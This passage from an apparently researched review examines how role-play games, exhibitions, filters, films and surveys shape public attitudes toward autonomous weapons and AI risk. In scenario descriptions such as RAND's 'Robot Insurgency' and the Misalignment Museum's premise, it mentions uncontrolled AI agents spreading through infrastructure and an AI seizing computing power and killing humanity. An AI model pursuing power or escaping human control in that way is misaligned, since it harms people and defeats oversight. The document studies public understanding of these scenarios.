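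These patterns come from a structured elicitation (a set procedure for collecting expert judgement) with only three senior facilitators. Facilitators see many games and can notice things that a player in one session would miss. But they may also remember the dramatic sessions best, and their own rulings influenced what happened. One lesson in the 2019 paper was also, by the paper's own account, partly an artefact of the game's mechanics. If a designer expects a race and rewards teams for being first, a race in the game is weak evidence about the real world.

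A more tightly controlled game supports part of the facilitators' account. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one a step and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time would therefore face a 30% chance.

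Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and players' appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. Exploratory analyses suggested that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so, and when they were behind. This fits what *Intelligence Rising*'s facilitators saw, even though nobody had asked these players to act like a chief executive. The experiment measured how people behave in a race, but not whether they left with different views about AI.

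Other role-plays begin after AI has already escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour exercise by the research organisation RAND. Ten to sixteen people play the president's top national security advisers. They first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched it and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

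Participants recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they wanted a quick way to identify the attacker. They also asked for backup systems and a plan made in advance. Many doubted that the government could do much once the agents had spread so widely, but RAND had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is more useful for identifying what officials could do beforehand, which *Universal Paperclips* never shows its players.

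Other groups have adopted the format. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, offers its own tabletop exercise, which has had more than 200 participants, including policymakers, according to a description at SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. At HvA, a university of applied sciences in Amsterdam, 30 students and staff played "Age of Intelligence" in December 2024. Besides the five teams representing governments and companies, the game had roles for an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. Those two roles gave the public some way to interfere with the race, a possibility that is easy to overlook when every player is a president or a chief executive.

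### Almost no tests of learning

*Intelligence Rising*'s developers survey players before and after each exercise, and CSER promised to publish the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the facilitators' findings in *Futures* in February 2025, but described the evaluation of participants as still forthcoming, and it doesn't appear to have come out since. There also seems to be no published controlled study of whether *Universal Paperclips* or *Horizon Zero Dawn* changes what players know or believe about AI.

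*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) offers the closest evidence, though its game is about how image generators portray people and cultures. Players answered seven open questions before and after six rounds. The researchers graded each answer as accurate, flawed or showing no clear understanding, and they present the results as preliminary evidence of learning. Players answered the final questions right after the game, so their answers can't show whether the learning lasted. Knowing that an image generator is biased is also very different from judging whether an AI might escape control.

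Role-plays may not need to change many minds, because their influence depends on who attends, as with a screening for Reagan. At four to twelve players each, 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* would have reached only about 170 to 520 people. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that he wanted to run the game for members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination between rivals.

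## What do exhibitions and virtual experiences add?

*Intelligence Rising* takes an afternoon and a skilled facilitator. Exhibitions and phone filters demand much less, since people can walk in off the street or point a camera at their own face. They also involve people more directly than films like *Slaughterbots*, which shows drones hunting strangers, because a machine scans the visitors themselves or restricts how they answer moral questions.

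### A filter that hunts its user

On 2 November 2021 Amnesty International (2021) and Stop Killer Robots released *Escape the Scan*, a filter for Instagram and Facebook that they called "a terrifying glimpse of the future of war, policing and border control". It uses augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a live camera picture. Users see a robot's scan closing in on their face and have to move around to escape it before time runs out. For two weeks, shoppers could also try a large version at Westfield Stratford City, a shopping centre in east London. According to Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, the filter imitates facial recognition, movement sensors and attacks without meaningful human control, all of which weapons developers were already working on.

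The campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted users of *Could you escape killer robots?* to conclude that they could not escape a real autonomous weapon. It told people who lost that they could "just try again", but that a real target would probably have no escape. The weapon might pick someone because of their race or gender, or because they were standing near somebody else.

The game undermines this lesson. If Bogost is right that people learn from a game's rules, players learn from the filter that a quick person can dodge a killer robot, and only those who read the accompanying text learn otherwise. A filter that nobody could beat would have conveyed the danger better, though perhaps fewer people would have shared it. The text also exaggerates in describing the technology as having no controls or limits. The laws of war already apply to every weapon, although no treaty deals specifically with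 autonomous weapons.

Unlike the first *Slaughterbots* film, the filter gave people something to do straight away. It linked to a petition for new international law because, according to a Stop Killer Robots brief (2021), policymakers needed to feel "that the world is watching". The petition received 17,000 signatures in four weeks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024). But the campaign also promoted the petition with videos and social media posts, and it didn't publish how many people used the filter. A separate petition link for filter users would have shown how many signatures came from them.

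### People as data

The campaign's exhibition *Automated by Design* opened near the United Nations headquarters in New York on 13 October 2023. It is about "digital dehumanisation", which Stop Killer Robots' *Exhibition launch* (2023) defines as reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. The studio Identity 2.0 created the exhibition with support from Amnesty and Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist association. Visitors follow a timeline of autonomous weapons, play a game that allows only two answers, and use a digital tool that explains facial recognition. They also watch a video about why technology may not improve human decisions, according to SGI's *New Exhibition Explores Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Digital Dehumanisation* (2023).

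The organisers wanted visitors to see autonomous weapons as relevant to their own families and communities. The introduction to the online version, Stop Killer Robots' *Automated by Design*, says, "This isn't an imagined future." Most visitors have already encountered facial recognition, so this is a sensible answer to people who dismiss killer robots as science fiction, as the Russian ambassador did in Geneva. But it risks blurring the problem of autonomous weapons with that of facial recognition. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not help someone wrongly identified as a suspect by a police camera, and a visitor could reasonably leave wanting rules for cameras instead.

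About 62 people attended the launch, including diplomats and UN officials. That autumn a General Assembly committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 164 votes in favour. The exhibition deserves little credit for this. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes direct lobbying of representatives from 171 states, far more than could have had a diplomat at the launch.

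### Sixteen questions, two answers

Fat Rat Films' *Working with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots* (2022) describes an event the production company staged in May 2022, where 33 members of the public answered 16 moral dilemmas at Amnesty's London offices. Coloured blocks of light formed two circles on the floor, one for yes and one for no. Matt Mahmoudi, who advises Amnesty on AI and human rights, asked the questions in quick succession, and participants answered by walking into a circle. They had to stay silent, so they could not qualify their answers. An overhead camera recorded how the group divided, and the company interviewed participants afterwards for one-minute films.

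The event is best understood as a companion to *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary that Stop Killer Robots released the same month, with Amnesty among its supporters. The two have the same sponsors and the same central device, in which ordinary people answer increasingly difficult moral questions with a yes or a no. SGI's *Launch of Immoral Code, a New Documentary by Stop Killer Robots* (2022) calls this part of the film a "social study". The event appears to be separate from that study, because the film's questions come from a computer screen rather than a host, and a different company made the film. Stop Killer Robots' *Immoral Code* credits the production, filming and editing to the agency Nice and Serious.

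Both works lead people to conclude that a life-or-death decision can't be reduced to yes or no, and that a machine should therefore not make it. Short of the Week's *Immoral Code* (2022) praises the film for letting viewers answer along with the people on screen, since documentaries that lecture tend to leave audiences passive. The reviewer discloses that one of the film's creative team also writes for the site, but the point is a good one, because viewers who hesitate over a question feel the difficulty themselves instead of hearing an expert describe it.

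The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. Participants struggled partly because the organisers allowed them only two answers and no discussion, but soldiers under fire face a similar constraint, since they must either shoot or hold fire, often with seconds to decide. The exercise of walking into a circle doesn't show that machines should not make such decisions. A campaigner would also have to argue that people make them better, or that a person must be responsible for them even if machines are more accurate.

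### An apology for killing most of humanity

The Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in March 2023, deals with an AI that has escaped control, whereas Stop Killer Robots campaigns about weapons that carry out their owners' orders. The museum's curator, Audrey Kim, became interested in AI safety while working for the driverless-car company Cruise. She imagined an AI that seizes most of the world to get more computing power and kills almost everyone, then realises that this was wrong and builds a museum in humanity's memory.

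Visitors enter the San Francisco exhibition as survivors of an AI that destroyed humanity. A monitor delivers an apology addressed to each of them by appearance, in one case to a "person with smile cap and mustache", according to the AFP report in The Star, *At San Francisco exhibition, AI 'sorry' for destroying humanity*. They can kneel and talk to an AI that answers in the "voice of God", or watch two robot vacuum cleaners carrying brooms that evoke the sorcerer's apprentice. A sculpture of two people embracing, built from about 15,000 paperclips, refers to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, the AI that players control in *Universal Paperclips*. Downstairs, a machine running the language model GPT-3 writes spiteful verses about humanity.

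Kim told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that something tangible could improve people's understanding, and that she wanted technology workers to think harder about the consequences of their work. She thought it "highly unlikely" that an AI would turn her own atoms into paperclips, but she thought AI could have other destructive outcomes and that people could still prevent them.

The story gets the AI's motive right. The AI kills people because it wants computing power, not because it hates them, which broadly fits Omohundro's argument about AI drives. The apology is more misleading, because visitors may infer that a cleverer AI would have realised sooner that killing people was wrong. Bostrom's maximiser would keep making paperclips however clever it became. Mission Local's reporter described a misaligned AI as one with "an underdeveloped knowledge and acceptance of ethics", but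 knowing ethics would not help if the AI did not accept it.

The visitors Mission Local quoted on opening night mostly worked in technology and already had opinions about AI. One was excited about it. Another said, half joking, that humanity was just an incubator for the next intelligence. A third, Paul McKellar, thought it was reasonable to worry about AI but hard to, "because it's very far away".

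The hundred tickets for the Misalignment Museum's opening sold out within two days, and a venture capital firm promised $250,000. After its first run ended in May, the museum moved to Thrive City, the plaza around a basketball arena. It was due to open there on 21 September, according to Chase Center's *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023). The plaza's page for the museum later listed it as temporarily closed, with a reopening planned for 2025.

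### Counting visitors

| Work | What people do | Known reach | Evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Escape the Scan* | Dodge a scan of their own face | No count of users | 17,000 signatures, from the whole campaign |
| *Automated by Design* | Try tools that treat people as data | About 62 at the launch | None published |
| Amnesty event | Walk to yes or no | 33 participants | Interviews afterwards |
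| *Immoral Code* | Watch, and perhaps answer along | Over 150,000 YouTube views by the end of 2022 | None published |
| Misalignment Museum | Look, listen and talk to machines | 100 tickets for the opening | Remarks to reporters |

*Immoral Code* had over 4,500 YouTube views for every person who walked between the circles at Amnesty. Stop Killer Robots also counted more than 400 people at the film's London premiere, and its *Annual Report 2022* (2024) mentions screenings in more than 20 countries. But a YouTube viewer can leave after answering the first question, while the people at Amnesty had to take a position on all 16 in front of strangers. The organisers presumably wanted both kinds of audience, since they turned the event into short films for social media.

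None of the organisers published visitors' answers to the same questions before and after a visit. Fat Rat Films lists the "key outcomes" of the Amnesty event as one experience, 33 participants, 16 dilemmas and three films, which are counts of what the organisers produced. The divisions in the two circles aren't a useful poll either. Even if the 33 people had been a random sample of the public, the margin of error on an even split would have been about 17 percentage points. Campaigners who want to know whether this kind of involvement persuades people have to rely on experiments about other subjects.

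### Video against text

One simple theory is that immersive works persuade because they are vivid. If so, moving pictures and sound should arouse more feeling than a page of text, and that feeling should carry over into opinions about policy. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (July 2026) reports a direct test in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance. They presented a foreign policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the same kind of long text without images, or a short vignette (the few plain sentences that such surveys normally use).

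The video did not have the strongest effect, although the researchers had expected it to. They could not distinguish its effects on emotions and policy preferences from those of the plain long text, and it did marginally worse than the text with images. All three long versions beat the short vignette on every measure except participants' attentiveness. The extra detail in the long versions seems to have mattered more than the video format.

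An AI-generated video made for a survey is arguably a poor substitute for *Slaughterbots*, which had a professional script and a real professor. Finding no clear difference between two formats also doesn't prove that they work equally well. Nor does the experiment test whether people would choose to watch or read the material, and video may be worth its cost mainly because people choose to watch it. Survey participants read a long text because the researchers ask them to, but few of the people who watched *Slaughterbots* online would have read several pages about drones.

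### Writing yourself into the disaster

McKellar's remark about AI being "very far away" describes a problem psychologists call psychological distance. People think more abstractly about events that seem remote in time or place, unlikely, or likely to happen only to others. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this distance by having people write about a disaster as if it were part of their own lives. Their two experiments dealt with cuts to American science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, not the risks of AI.

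Participants first filled in a form about their circumstances. One AI program used their answers to write the opening of a story, a second predicted how the event would affect them, and a third combined the two into a plot. Participants then continued the story themselves for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, a fourth program suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. In the science experiment, they wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. In the satellite experiment, they wrote about an attack that disrupted their day.

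The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to one of two comparison groups. One group read a story by experts on the same general subject. The other used the same writing program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or living in a world where sounds turn into colours. The science experiment had 1,007 participants and the satellite experiment had 894. The table gives the advantage, in standard deviations, of the people who wrote about the disaster.

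| Outcome | Against readers of an expert story | Against people writing about something unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Policy attitudes, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Closeness means how relevant and imaginable people found the risk in their own lives. It rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes didn't change consistently with it. On science funding, the average participant who wrote about the disaster was more supportive than about 56% of the people who read the expert story. On satellites, the figure was about 71%.

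Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate of the expert story's effect. Compared with unrelated writing, the story made science funding feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations. Support for funding was slightly lower, but that difference could easily be chance. For satellites, the story increased closeness by about 0.52 standard deviations and support by only 0.13. So a risk can feel much more personal while opinions about policy barely change, and campaigners who only show people a disaster should expect that result.

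Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes toward satellites moved more because fewer people had made up their minds about them. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes toward it. In the science funding experiment, writing about the disaster moved the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject but had almost no effect on the others. The same explanation fits Reagan's different reactions to *The Day After* and *WarGames*, and the newcomers at the Harvard talk on AI risk. AI gets so much news coverage that it may now be closer to science funding than to satellites, though many people have probably never considered rules for autonomous weapons.

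The participants' complaints are also useful. Some rejected specific details, such as the 14-month wait, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so interested in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy, or said the story never explained how better security could have prevented the attack. *Escape the Scan* also risks distracting users from policy, because someone busy dodging has no reason to think about treaties.

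The experiments can't show which part of the writing task caused the effect. Participants who wrote about the disaster got a personal story, took part in writing it and had help from an AI, and the researchers didn't test these separately. The comparison story about science was also quite different, since it described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. Everyone answered immediately afterwards, so the closeness they felt could have faded by the following week.

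### Headsets and lasting effects

Virtual reality (VR) surrounds people more completely than any of these works, because a headset replaces everything they can see with a computer-generated scene. Its keenest supporters have called VR "the ultimate empathy machine". *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Herrera and Konrath, 2021) tested that claim by pooling 43 studies with 5,644 participants. VR made people more compassionate but no better at imagining how someone else sees things. It also worked no better than cheaper methods, such as reading about a person and imagining their life, and elaborate headsets worked no better than cardboard ones.

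Their explanation is that a moving scene can arouse compassion automatically, while understanding another person's view takes effort. VR supplies the whole scene, so users may have less to work out for themselves.

Feeling compassion is different from supporting a policy, and most studies measure either one only right after the virtual experience. One exception is *Building Long-Term Empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018), which followed participants for eight weeks. Some used a headset to experience losing their job and home, while others read a written account and imagined becoming homeless. Both groups reported similar empathy for homeless people, but the headset group's attitudes were more positive and lasted longer, and more of them signed a petition in support of the homeless.

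So effects on attitudes can last for two months, at least when the aim is sympathy for people whom users might meet on the street. A VR scene of a drone attack would try to arouse fear instead, and the effect of fear depends more on whether people see a remedy, so the two-month result may not carry over.

### Making the danger personal

Vividness alone was not enough, since the AI-generated video did not beat the plain text and VR produced no more empathy than reading and imagining. The As-If Machine added a connection to the participant's own life. Its programs contributed the physical details, with words such as "street" and "kitchen", while participants contributed most of the feeling, with words such as "worried" and "panic". Many said they had discovered how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card. The gains in closeness came mainly from people who would otherwise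 have felt that the issue had very little to do with them.

By that standard, the existing works often involve visitors only shallowly. *Escape the Scan* uses a person's face but requires only quick movement, and the museum's monitor detects a visitor's cap but nothing about their life. The Amnesty event required more thought, though about imaginary dilemmas. *Automated by Design* comes closest, because it starts from technology that visitors already live with. A stronger version might have visitors work out how a weapon could mistake them for a target on an ordinary day, and which rule would have prevented it. Including the rule matters because closeness alone did so little to increase support for science funding.

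A deeply involving experience no longer has to be limited to 33 people in a room. The As-If Machine runs in a web browser and its code is public, so a campaign could use it to offer a personal story to as many people as *Escape the Scan* could reach. But whoever runs it chooses the scenario, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that it could make an invented risk feel as close as a real one. In one participant's story, the program added a phone call to an aunt who had died.

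## Does watching science fiction shape views of autonomous weapons and AI?

Almost everyone who watches *Slaughterbots* or plays *Escape the Scan* has seen killer robots before. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and many adults have been watching films about machines hunting people ever since. Critics of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons argue that such films, together with the campaigners' own vocabulary, have frightened the public into opposing these weapons. If they are right, the polls that campaigners quote partly reflect Hollywood's influence.

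### Would people object less to a duller name?

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who interviewed leading campaigners for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, used a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to study public views of autonomous weapons. She described the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* The survey found that 55% opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, while 26% at least somewhat favoured them and 18% weren't sure. Opposition was strongest on the far left and far right. Active-duty troops were more opposed than the general public, so unfamiliarity with war can't be the main reason people object.

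Carpenter varied the wording to see whether the label mattered. Half the respondents read about robotic "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half about "lethal robots". A second question asked whether they supported the campaign to ban "killer robots" or, for half of them, "fully autonomous weapons". The answers barely differed, and 53% supported the campaign. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter used this result against a Forbes writer who had accused campaigners of scare tactics. She concluded that the campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

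With 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a true effect of three or four points. It also showed people the phrase only once, whereas headlines have repeated it for years, often beside a picture of a Terminator. But the critics claimed that the label had created a climate of fear, and the survey should have detected an effect that large.

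Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Opponents most often wrote that machines can't match human judgement of a situation. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or the possibility of error, and some called the idea "terrifying". One undecided respondent wrote of "the terminator in real life", but few people referred to fiction. That is only weak evidence that fiction had no influence, because people often don't know where their beliefs came from.

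Campaigners care about these surveys for legal as well as political reasons. Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners therefore argue that widespread revulsion at autonomous weapons counts against the weapons in law. They later commissioned a larger Ipsos poll, conducted in 26 countries in December 2018. According to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019), 61% of respondents opposed the weapons and 22% supported them.

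### The science fiction fans

Kevin Young and Carpenter examined the influence of films more directly in a 2018 article, which they summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had science fiction in mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

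| What differed between respondents | Who decided it | Difference in opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label "killer robots" | The researchers, at random | None detected |
| Film questions before or after | The researchers, at random | None detected overall |
| How much science fiction they had seen | The respondents themselves | Heavy viewers were more opposed |
| Film questions first, among heavy viewers | The researchers chose the order, but not who was a heavy viewer | Opposition was stronger still |

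Young and Carpenter call the 2013 comparison of labels an "earlier exploratory analysis", so the two results may come from the same respondents and may not be independent tests.

The result for heavy viewers does not show that films caused their opposition, because these viewers chose how much science fiction to watch. People who were already wary of armed machines may enjoy films that portray such machines as dangerous.

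Their stronger reaction to the film questions doesn't settle whether watching the films shaped their views either. Because the question order was random, the reminder probably made these viewers more wary, though the result could be a fluke, which is more likely in a small subgroup than in the whole sample. But the list of titles could have revived either fears that the films created or fears that drew people to the films in the first place.

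The lack of an effect on everyone else is also only limited evidence that films don't shape views. Reading a list of titles is a much weaker reminder than watching a film. Nearly every American also has some idea of what a Terminator is, so the survey had no group that fiction had never reached. If films had raised everyone's opposition by the same amount decades ago, neither the order of the questions nor a comparison of heavy and light viewers would reveal it. The experiment does make it unlikely that campaigners can frighten most people just by mentioning killer robots.

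Counting the films people have seen may also be a poor way to measure what they learned, because the films don't all carry the same warning. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, pointed out that stories about killer robots vary a lot and don't always end in an uprising. In *Terminator 2*, for instance, one of the killer robots protects the hero.

### When the weapons would save soldiers

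Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know how well public opposition to autonomous weapons would hold up once politicians argued for them. In a 2016 article, he put a version of Carpenter's question to an online sample that was not fully representative of Americans. Among respondents given no further information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops from attack, or that they would work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

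Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that he had tested only arguments for the weapons. He had not asked anyone to imagine the weapons malfunctioning, killing civilians or making war more likely, although her own respondents had raised such worries. She compared his questions to surveys that ask people whether they support torture after telling them that it works. She argued that researchers who want to measure conscience should ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers.

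Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had also told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had not described them as worse, because Carpenter's survey had already found opposition without any prompting and he expected unfavourable information to increase it. If favourable information had failed to win anyone over, he said, that would have been especially strong evidence of deep opposition. He added that Carpenter's question wasn't neutral either, since people who dislike all weapons would oppose autonomous ones too.

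Horowitz's defence of his design is reasonable, but he showed only that favourable arguments can move opinion, not which way opinion would go if people heard both sides, as they would in a public debate. Carpenter's 55% is a good estimate of people's first reaction to an unfamiliar subject, but a poor predictor of how they would vote after a year of argument. A campaign film would have to compete with whatever governments say in reply, as *The Day After* did when the secretary of state appeared on television right after the broadcast.

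### Accuracy, responsibility and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three circumstances that might affect opposition to autonomous weapons. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations mission against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria, whose commander has found a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents said whether they would prefer the UN commander to send a drone whose pilot chooses the target or a drone that chooses its own.

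The researchers randomly divided them into five groups. One read nothing about the drones' accuracy. Another read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. A third read that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to do so, and a fourth read that it was much more likely. The last group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians.

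In the group that read nothing about accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing it are the share who did divided by the share who didn't, or 0.07 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.075. Saying that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, which corresponds to 13% of respondents. Giving the autonomous drone a modest advantage multiplied the odds by a further 10.24, to about 1.55. Converting back,

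1.55 ÷ (1 + 1.55) ≈ 0.61,

so roughly 61% now preferred the machine. A much larger advantage had no clear additional effect, and a substantial minority still wanted a pilot.

Promising to hold officers accountable made no detectable difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who did were no less likely to choose one.

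Some opponents argue that a machine violates human dignity when it decides to kill. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the original respondents about this, partly by having them consider a machine that carries out executions. People more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link was much weaker among those who had read that the piloted drone would endanger more civilians. In the separate survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

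Carpenter's objection to Horowitz applies here too, because nobody read that the autonomous drone was *less* accurate. Many people seem to assume it is. In another sample, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer a pilot, so accuracy is not their only concern.

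Respondents also had to choose one of the drones, so the 61% may include people who would ban autonomous weapons if they could. The choice of enemy may matter too. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) warns that experiments in this field rely almost entirely on Americans and often describe "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

Rosendorf and his co-authors suggest that films about robots running amok may add to people's distrust of autonomous weapons, though they didn't test this. In *Slaughterbots*, by contrast, the drones kill exactly the people their owners select. Viewers who believe the film may conclude that these weapons are very accurate, which is the belief that most increased support for them in the experiment. The film also gives people another reason to oppose the weapons, which is that terrorists could buy them, but a question about a United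 Nations mission can't show how much that reason matters.

### What *The Hunger Games* did to its viewers

Unlike these researchers, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris showed participants film scenes, though the films were about tyranny rather than machines. In *The Hunger Games*, an oppressive government forces children to fight to the death, and the heroine joins a rebellion. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which some participants read a passage from a dystopian novel and then watched 16 to 18 minutes of scenes from the films based on the series.

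| Fieldwork | Participants | What the groups saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2015 | 272 adults recruited online | *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* (a similar story) or nothing |
| From December 2015 | 408 students at 28 colleges | *The Hunger Games*, fights and car crashes from *Fast and Furious*, or nothing |
| April 2016 | 293 students at one university | *The Hunger Games*, news about violent protests in Thailand, or nothing |

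Participants then rated how often various actions are justified against a government that people consider unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating for armed rebellion from 20 to 27, for violent protest from 21 to 27 and for damaging property from 28 to 34. Ratings of civil disobedience, already at 74 without the film, did not change. These shifts are points on the rating scale, not changes in the percentage of people who endorsed each action, although Jones and Paris call them "percentage points" in their summary for Good Authority. The average viewer still thought armed rebellion was rarely justified.

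The scenes from *Fast and Furious* had no significant effect, so violence on screen is probably not enough to explain the result. The comparison is imperfect, because those scenes lasted less than six minutes and came without a passage to read. In the third experiment, people who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest at 30, and those who saw the Thai news rated it at 23. But the film's effects on violent protest and rebellion were only about five points each compared with students who saw nothing, and those differences could have been due to chance.

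To check whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Jones and Paris asked everyone near the end what the study was for. Only 2 of 973 people guessed the hypothesis, and another 52 came fairly close. But participants answered soon after watching, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted.

The experiments found no evidence that dystopian stories make audiences cynical or passive, as many people expect. Trust in politicians didn't fall, nor did people's intentions to sign petitions, volunteer or contact their representatives. The third experiment also measured political efficacy, the feeling that one can understand and influence politics, and found no clear change. After watching *The Day After*, however, people felt less able to prevent nuclear war. One possible reason for the difference is that the heroine of *The Hunger Games* fights back,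 while the survivors in *The Day After* can only wait to die.

These results fit the earlier finding that audiences take general claims from fiction rather than specific details. Viewers learned nothing about any real government, but they became a little more sympathetic to rebels. A film about AI could have a similar side effect. The heroes of *Terminator 2* blow up a laboratory, and viewers might become more tolerant of sabotage, which a campaigner for a treaty might not want. No experiment seems to have tested this.

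### A clearer picture of robots

A film can also make an unfamiliar technology easier to imagine. For *Meaning Through Fiction*, a study from the mid-2010s, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. *Robot and Frank* is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanoid robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the comparison film, is about a man who says he is building a time machine. Both films came out in 2012 and run for just under an hour and a half, and the students found them equally absorbing.

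Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* felt afterwards that they had a clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people. The difference was one point on a five-point scale and was almost as large about 16 days later. This is one of the few experiments in this field to use an entire film and follow viewers for more than an evening.

The film did not make students detectably more willing to use such a robot or buy one. The estimated effect was 0.16 points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7. The researchers emphasise an indirect route, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea tended to feel that it suited their values, and those students were more willing to use one. Random assignment establishes that the film made the idea clearer, but the later links are only correlations. Students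 who already liked robots may have given higher ratings on all three measures.

The students also rated their own understanding, using statements such as whether they could name chores for a robot to do. Nobody checked whether they were right, so their ratings may not reflect what they actually understood. *The Terminator* has presumably given its viewers a very clear but misleading idea of dangerous AI. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might have produced more negative results than the gentle one they used.

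They also cite evidence that a story's setting affects how much people learn from it. In experiments by David Rapp and colleagues, readers used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but less often when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one. This supports using a realistic setting, as *Slaughterbots* does with its fake product launch in a world much like ours.

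### Worried people may choose worrying films

Surveys, which can cover far more viewing than any experiment, have not found that science fiction fans are simply more afraid of AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a nationally representative online survey. Some respondents thought of AI as social progress and others as a Pandora's box, and people who followed technology news were more likely to mention each idea. Those who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI. Researchers have found similar links between science fiction and support for gene editing and therapeutic cloning.

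This is consistent with Young and Carpenter, since a person can welcome AI in hospitals and oppose it in weapons. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening films steadily turn audiences against technology. David Kirby, who coined "the *WarGames* effect", argues that even menacing portrayals can make a new technology exciting.

How realistic people think films are may matter as well as how many they watch. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. People who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically were more likely to picture it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or carries out surveillance. They may have learned this from films, but someone who already expects a robot apocalypse will also find *The Terminator* more realistic.

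People's choice of films can by itself produce a large gap in opinion between viewers and non-viewers. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are worried about AI, and that a new film about it changes nobody's mind. If 60% of the worried people and 30% of the others see it, the audience will include 180 people who are worried and 210 who aren't. A survey would then find that 46% of viewers are worried, compared with 20% of non-viewers, and the 26-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of the film.

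Selection bias can just as easily make science fiction appear to increase support for AI. People who love technology probably watch more films about it, and they would support AI even if they had seen none. Researchers can adjust for age, education and politics, but not for earlier enthusiasm or fear that they didn't measure.

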